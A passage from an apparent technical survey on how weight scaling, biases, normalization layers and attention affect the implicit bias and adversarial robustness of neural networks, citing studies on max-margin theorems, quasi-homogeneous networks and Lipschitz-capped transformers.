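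Tsilivis, Frank and colleagues found that sign descent gave more robustness to ℓ∞ perturbations than gradient descent in two-layer ReLU networks without biases, contrary to what the dual-norm rule for linear classifiers would suggest. They trained the networks on random subsets of the data to tell handwritten 2s from 7s. Without perturbations, the two methods generalized about equally well. With ℓ∞ perturbations of up to 0.2, both reached 100% robust accuracy on the training set, but sign descent was 4.11 percentage points better on the test set, averaged over three runs. In convolutional networks with biases, trained on all ten digits, gradient descent did better, and its advantage grew with larger perturbations and fewer training examples.

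Yan and colleagues compared optimizers for adversarial training on CIFAR-10. The table gives accuracies in per cent for an 18-layer residual network trained with stochastic gradient descent (SGD) and with AdamW, a version of Adam with weight decay. The homogeneous theorems don't cover this network. Perturbations were limited to 8/255 in the ℓ∞ norm and 12 in the ℓ1 norm.

| Perturbations in training | Optimizer | Clean images | ℓ∞ attack | ℓ1 attack |
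|---|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ∞ | SGD | 78.60 | 45.81 | 8.05 |
| ℓ∞ | AdamW | 65.18 | 39.64 | 10.07 |
| ℓ1 | SGD | 84.08 | 17.10 | 53.05 |
| ℓ1 | AdamW | 71.50 | 21.83 | 49.62 |
| both | SGD | 79.21 | 40.84 | 52.15 |
| both | AdamW | 66.26 | 36.83 | 45.59 |

Robustness depended far more on the perturbation norm used in training than on the optimizer. Networks trained only on ℓ∞ perturbations had almost no robustness to ℓ1 attacks, which can change a few pixel values completely. Muon's ℓ∞ robustness was within two percentage points of SGD's when training included ℓ∞ perturbations.

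The linear rule would match AdamW with ℓ1 attacks, but the results don't fit it. After training on ℓ1 perturbations, AdamW did worse than SGD against ℓ1 attacks and better against ℓ∞ attacks. Its accuracy on clean images was also about 13 percentage points lower in every setting, so it may simply have trained these networks less well. Yan and colleagues list a single initial learning rate for all their convolutional networks, which may not have suited every optimizer.

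Yan and colleagues relate Muon's behaviour to a ceiling on the spectral norm of each weight matrix. For exact Muon updates, this ceiling is the larger of the norm's starting value and 1/λ, where λ is the weight decay. At their setting of λ = 0.0005, 1/λ is 2,000 per matrix, and the product over all the layers is far too large for a useful certificate. They describe the ceiling as a structural property, not a tight robustness guarantee. In a homogeneous network, neither a much lower ceiling nor a small Lipschitz constant would ensure robustness.

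## Networks that are not homogeneous

Many networks in use have biases in every layer, skip connections or normalization layers. Multiplying all their parameters by ten can change their predictions, because some parts of the output grow faster than others. But for many of these networks, scaling the parameters in a different way leaves every prediction unchanged.

### A bias in the output layer

Take the earlier two-neuron network, let training adjust the output weights too, and add an output bias c:

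f(θ; x) = v₁σ(w₁x + b₁) + v₂σ(w₂x + b₂) + c.

Suppose networks A and B both have output weights 1 and −1 and an output bias of 0.5. Network A has hidden parameters (0.5, 0.5, −0.5, 0.5) and outputs x + 0.5 for x between −1 and 1. Network B has hidden parameters (0.5, 0.5, −1, 1) and outputs 1.5x on the same interval. Multiplying all the parameters by α multiplies the neurons' contribution by α² but the output bias only by α, so the decision boundary moves. The table gives the boundary and the smallest radius for the training points −1 and +1.

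| All parameters multiplied by | Boundary of A | Smallest radius of A | Boundary of B | Smallest radius of B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | −1 | 0 | −0.33 | 0.67 |
| 1 | −0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 1 |
| 2 | −0.25 | 0.75 | 0.17 | 0.83 |
| 10 | −0.05 | 0.95 | 0.3 | 0.7 |
| → ∞ | 0 | 1 | 0.33 | 0.67 |

In networks that are not homogeneous, the scale of the weights does affect robustness, but smaller weights aren't always better. Network A keeps becoming more robust as its parameters grow, while network B is most robust at its original scale. As α grows, the output bias has less effect, and each network's decision boundary approaches the one it would have without the bias.

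Multiplying the output bias by α² instead of α restores the invariance. In a ReLU network with L layers, the general rule is to multiply the weights of layer l by α and its biases by α^l. If the outputs of layer l − 1 are scaled by α^(l−1), the weighted sums in layer l are scaled by α^l, and so are the biases. The final outputs are therefore scaled by α^L at every input, and the rest of the earlier proof applies. In a 16-layer network, doubling the weights requires multiplying the output biases by 65,536.

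This rule replaces the ray of a homogeneous network with a curve in parameter space. Robustness is constant along the curve but can vary along a ray, so the direction of the parameters no longer determines robustness. Their norms still can't be used to rank these networks by robustness, because each curve passes through every positive norm.

### Quasi-homogeneous networks

Kunin, Yamamura and colleagues (2022) generalize this rule in *The Asymmetric Maximum Margin Bias of Quasi-Homogeneous Neural Networks*. A network is quasi-homogeneous if each parameter θᵢ has a rate λᵢ ≥ 0 such that, for every s > 0, multiplying each θᵢ by s^λᵢ multiplies every output by s. At least one rate must be positive.

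| Network | Rates |
|---|---|
| Homogeneous of order L | 1/L for every parameter |
| L ReLU layers with biases | 1/L for weights, l/L for the biases of layer l |
| Σ vⱼσ(wⱼ·x + xⱼ), with a skip connection | 1 for v, 0 for w |
| Normalization before a linear last layer | 1 for the last layer, 0 for all earlier layers |

Kunin and colleagues extend Lyu and Li's theorem on gradient flow to these networks. In the limit, the parameters again satisfy the first-order conditions of a max-margin problem, but its objective includes only the parameters with the highest rate. Multiplying the outputs of a two-layer network by a million along its curve multiplies the output bias by a million and every other parameter by a thousand, so the parameters with the highest rate come to dominate the norm. These are only the output biases in a fully connected network with biases, and the weights and biases of the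 last layer in ResNet-18, an 18-layer residual network with batch normalization.

The theorem also assumes that the parameters converge after they are rescaled along the curve to a fixed size, and that the network cannot separate the training data without the fastest-scaling group.

Kunin and colleagues use a linear classifier to show that this objective can ruin robustness. The two classes fill balls of radius r around μ and −μ, where μ is a unit vector, approximately (0.87, 0.43, 0.25). In the homogeneous model, the trainable parameters are the classifier's three weights. In the quasi-homogeneous model, the first weight is a parameter, the second is a product of five parameters, and the third is a product of ten. Both models can represent the same classifiers. Robustness here is the distance from the decision boundary to the nearest ball. The table gives the values from the paper's formulas.

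| Ball radius r | Homogeneous model | Quasi-homogeneous model | First weight of the latter, at unit length |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.83 |
| 0.7 | 0.30 | 0.26 | 0.70 |
| 0.6 | 0.40 | 0.30 | 0.55 |
| 0.55 | 0.45 | 0.27 | 0.42 |
| 0.51 | 0.49 | 0.15 | 0.20 |
| → 0.5 | → 0.50 | → 0 | → 0 |

As the balls shrink, the gap between them widens and the homogeneous model's robustness rises linearly, as 1 − r. The quasi-homogeneous model's robustness rises at first and then collapses. Its objective includes only the first weight, so training relies on the other two weights as much as the data allow. Near r = 0.5, the other two coordinates are almost enough to separate the balls, so the first weight shrinks towards zero and the boundary turns until it touches both balls.

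Simulations of gradient flow agreed with the formulas. Below r = 0.5, the first weight is unnecessary, so the theorem no longer applies. In the simulations, the model discarded that weight and its robustness recovered, but it collapsed again at r = 0.25, where the third coordinate alone is enough. Kunin and colleagues conjecture that training discards the fastest-scaling groups one after another whenever they are unnecessary for the data.

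Unequal rates can therefore destroy robustness, but it is hard to say how often they do. The depths of 1, 5 and 10 are artificial, and the comparison is with a homogeneous model of order 1. Kunin and colleagues acknowledge that a homogeneous linear network of higher order would favour sparse classifiers, which might be less robust too.

### Networks that are close to homogeneous

Cai, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent for Non-Homogeneous Deep Networks*, instead require a network's departure from homogeneity to become negligible as the parameters grow. In a homogeneous network of order M, the difference ∇f·θ − Mf is zero by Euler's theorem. They let this difference grow at most like ‖θ‖^(M−1), one power more slowly than the outputs can, and they also limit the growth of the outputs and their gradients. In the two-neuron network with an output bias, M is 2 and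 the difference is −c, which is never larger than ‖θ‖ in absolute value.

Such a network has a homogeneous part,

f_H(θ; x) = lim f(rθ; x)/r^M as r → ∞.

In the example, the limit is the network without its output bias. In general, the limit has no biases after the first layer, and smooth activations such as GELU become ReLU. Ordinary skip connections also disappear. If the weights of a block x + Vσ(Wx) are multiplied by r, its output becomes x + r²Vσ(Wx). After division by r², the skipped signal is x/r², which goes to zero as r grows. Without batch normalization, ResNet-18 is near-homogeneous of order 18, and its homogeneous part has no skip connections.

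Training must also reach a low enough loss. Let P(‖θ‖) be the polynomial with which Cai and colleagues bound the difference between f and f_H. The loss, summed over the training set, must at some time fall below

e^(−P(‖θ‖)).

Every output margin then exceeds P(‖θ‖), so the homogeneous part alone classifies all the training examples correctly. For the two-neuron network, P(‖θ‖) is ‖θ‖. Doubling all of network A's parameters gives a summed exponential loss of 0.057, which is above the threshold of 0.027. Tripling the original parameters gives a loss of 0.0006, which is below the threshold of 0.0045, so the condition holds.

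Scaling up the parameters in this way always works if the homogeneous part can separate the data, but training has to reach the threshold without this scaling. Cai and colleagues prove that it does for one two-layer network with skip connections, initialized at zero and trained on symmetric, linearly separable data.

From then on, gradient flow behaves much as it does in a homogeneous network. The norm of the parameters grows like (ln t)^(1/M), and their direction converges. If the network is also continuously differentiable in its parameters and its gradient approaches a homogeneous limit fast enough, the limiting direction is a KKT direction of the max-margin problem for f_H. These conditions exclude ReLU. They also exclude GELU and similar smooth activations, because f_H is then a ReLU network, while the gradient condition implies that f_H is continuously differentiable. Squared ReLU meets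 both conditions. Cai and colleagues prove similar results for gradient descent with any fixed step size, if the network is twice differentiable and the loss is already small relative to the inverse of the step size.

The homogeneous part, f_H, also determines the limiting decision boundary. At any input where f_H is nonzero for the limiting direction of the weights, the trained network's prediction eventually matches the sign of f_H, so scale invariance holds again in the limit.

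In a deep network, that limit may take extremely long to reach because the norm grows slowly. A skip connection around two layers contributes a term two orders lower than the leading one. At order 18, the relative weight of that term falls by only about 7% between t = 1,000 and t = 1,000,000. The limit of a ResNet-18 is a network without skip connections, so it is probably a poor guide to the robustness of a ResNet-18 trained in practice.

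For fully connected networks with biases, the two theorems apply to different data. The theorem of Kunin and colleagues requires that the network can't separate the training set without its output biases, while that of Cai and colleagues requires that it can. The theorems therefore don't contradict each other, even though the objective in the first contains only the output biases and the homogeneous part in the second contains none of them.

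Lyu and Li also trained versions of their digit network and their VGGNet with biases in every layer. The normalized margin, computed while ignoring the biases after the first layer, kept rising after the networks had fitted their data. This suggests that biases need not prevent the margin's usual growth. However, Lyu and Li measured robustness only on the digit network without biases after the first layer.

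### Normalization layers

With batch normalization, the scale of some weights does not affect the outputs. For each neuron, batch normalization subtracts the mean of the neuron's weighted sums over a batch of examples and divides by their standard deviation. It then applies a trained scale and shift. For example, weighted sums of 1 and 3 have mean 2 and standard deviation 1, so they normalize to −1 and 1. If the neuron's incoming weights grow tenfold, the sums become 10 and 30, which also normalize to −1 and 1.

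The weights before a normalization layer therefore have order 0, and each neuron's weights can be scaled by a different factor. *Four Things Everyone Should Know to Improve Batch Normalization* (2019) points out that the invariance is exact only without the small constant ε that software adds to the variance. With ε = 10⁻⁵, dividing the weights in the example by 1,000 would shrink the results to about ±0.3. After training, batch normalization uses stored means and variances, so anyone who rescales the weights also has to rescale the stored values to match.

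Shrinking these weights through weight decay doesn't simplify the function, but it does make each training step turn them further. Let w be the incoming weights of one normalized neuron. Rescaling w doesn't change the loss, so the gradient is perpendicular to w, and doubling w halves the gradient. A step with learning rate η therefore turns w by an angle of about ηg/‖w‖², where g is the length of the gradient when w is rescaled to norm 1. *L2 Regularization versus Batch and Weight Normalization* (2017) calls η/‖w‖² the effective learning rate. Starting with weights C times as large has the same effect as dividing the learning rate by C², as *Theoretical Analysis of Auto Rate-Tuning by Batch Normalization* (2018) notes.

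A step perpendicular to w always makes w longer. This growth comes from the finite step size, since the norm would stay constant under gradient flow. *An Exponential Learning Rate Schedule for Deep Learning* (2019) describes the growth as automatic tuning, because a longer w changes direction more slowly. Weight decay shortens w, and *On the Periodic Behavior of Neural Network Training with Batch Normalization* (2021) compares the two effects to centrifugal and centripetal forces.

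They can balance. Each gradient step adds η²g²/‖w‖² to the squared norm, and weight decay of strength λ removes about 2ηλ‖w‖². At equilibrium, ‖w‖⁴ = ηg²/(2λ), and w turns by an angle of

√(2ηλ)

per step. *Online Normalization for Training Neural Networks* (2019) gives this expression as the effective learning rate at equilibrium. With η = 0.1 and λ = 0.0005 it is 0.01 radians, or about 0.6 degrees. Quadrupling λ makes w shorter by a factor of 1.41 and doubles the angle.

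Experiments support this account. In *Three Mechanisms of Weight Decay Regularization* (2018), the effective learning rate of a batch-normalized network fell tenfold over the first 50 passes through the data without weight decay, but stayed roughly constant within each stage of the learning-rate schedule with it. The paper attributes nearly all of weight decay's benefit for generalization to this difference. *Rotational Equilibrium* (2023) describes Li and Arora's result that an exponentially increasing learning rate can replace weight decay on scale-invariant weights.

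The scale-invariance account doesn't cover every layer. *FixNorm* (2021) points out that no normalization follows the final fully connected layer, and that applying weight decay to this layer clearly affects the results. *When Does Scale-Invariant Optimization Become Unstable?* (2026) derives exact training dynamics for a simplified linear model with normalization, but leaves optimizers with decoupled weight decay, such as AdamW, to future work.

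Suppose a batch-normalized network is more robust when trained with stronger weight decay. The smaller norm of the weights before its normalization layers can't by itself be the reason, since scaling those weights up would leave every prediction unchanged. Training may have reached a different direction because each update turns smaller weights further, or weight decay may have acted on the network's other parameters.

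The max-margin theorem for quasi-homogeneous networks is even less informative about robustness in this case, because its objective contains only the last layer's weights. Kunin and colleagues study networks that normalize the last hidden layer and are flexible enough to give each training example any normalized features. At the best solution, all training examples of a class have the same features, and the weight vectors of the classes are equally long and equally far apart, a pattern called neural collapse. With ten classes and a required margin of 1, each weight vector has length 0.9. The length doesn't depend on how quickly the features change when an attacker alters the image, so the optimal norm is the same for robust and fragile networks.

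### Transformers

Transformers, the networks behind large language models, usually combine normalization layers with softmax attention. Cai and colleagues exclude both from their theorem. An attention layer multiplies its inputs by a query matrix and a key matrix, computes scores from the products, and uses softmax to turn the scores into weights for averaging over positions in the text. Doubling both matrices quadruples the scores. If two positions had scores of 1 and 0, their scores become 4 and 0, and their weights change from 0.73 and 0.27 to 0.98 and 0.02. Scaling the matrices therefore changes what the layer computes, unless the layer normalizes the queries and keys before computing the scores.

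The last layer is an exception in any architecture. If it is linear and has no bias, multiplying its weights by a positive number multiplies all the logits by that number at every input. This doesn't change the predicted class, the most likely next token or any robustness radius. If the last layer has a bias, the bias must be multiplied by the same number. A language model that samples from its probabilities can still generate different text, because scaling the logits has the same effect as changing the temperature. Some language models also use their last weight matrix to encode the input tokens, so scaling it can change their predictions.

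Last-layer scaling matters for attempts to make transformers robust by limiting their weights. In *Training Transformers with Enforced Lipschitz Bounds*, Newhouse, Hess and colleagues (2025) removed the normalization layers, rescaled the attention and skip connections, and capped the norms of the weight matrices throughout training. From these caps they computed an upper bound on the Lipschitz constant. The table compares two of their 145-million-parameter transformers with an unconstrained baseline on internet text.

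| Model | Lipschitz bound | Next-token accuracy | Largest activation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | none | 39.4% | 148,480 |
| Weight norms capped at 16 | 10²⁶⁴ | 39.5% | 160 |
| Weight norms capped at 1 | 10 | 21.2% | 14 |

A bound of 10²⁶⁴ is useless as a guarantee, although the small activations suggest that the network operates far from this worst case. The bound of 10 isn't a measure of robustness either, because dividing the last layer of the more accurate model by 10²⁶⁴ would, in exact arithmetic, lower its bound to 1 without changing its predicted tokens. Newhouse and colleagues mention that dividing a classifier's logits lowers its bound, and they chose not to do this.

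Unlike in a bias-free ReLU network, the cap on the other matrices restricts the model, because it limits how sharply attention can distinguish between positions. This may explain part of the lost accuracy.

Newhouse and colleagues tested the adversarial robustness of two small fully connected networks trained on CIFAR-10. One had a Lipschitz bound of 15.2, and the other, trained with AdamW and ordinary weight decay, had a bound of 7,618.8. Both classified about 45% of clean images correctly. The network with the lower bound stayed more accurate as Euclidean perturbations of 2,000 test images grew.

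The gap between the two bounds can't explain this result by itself, because dividing the last layer of the AdamW network by about 500 would close the gap without making the network more robust. The networks must differ in some other way, perhaps because the caps changed the proportions between the weights during training. The network with the lower bound also lost confidence in the correct class more gradually, but smaller logits alone could produce that. Repeating the attack after matching the scale of the logits would show whether the difference in accuracy depends on that scale. The experiment doesn't show whether capping the weights makes a transformer more robust, because Newhouse and colleagues didn't attack their transformers.
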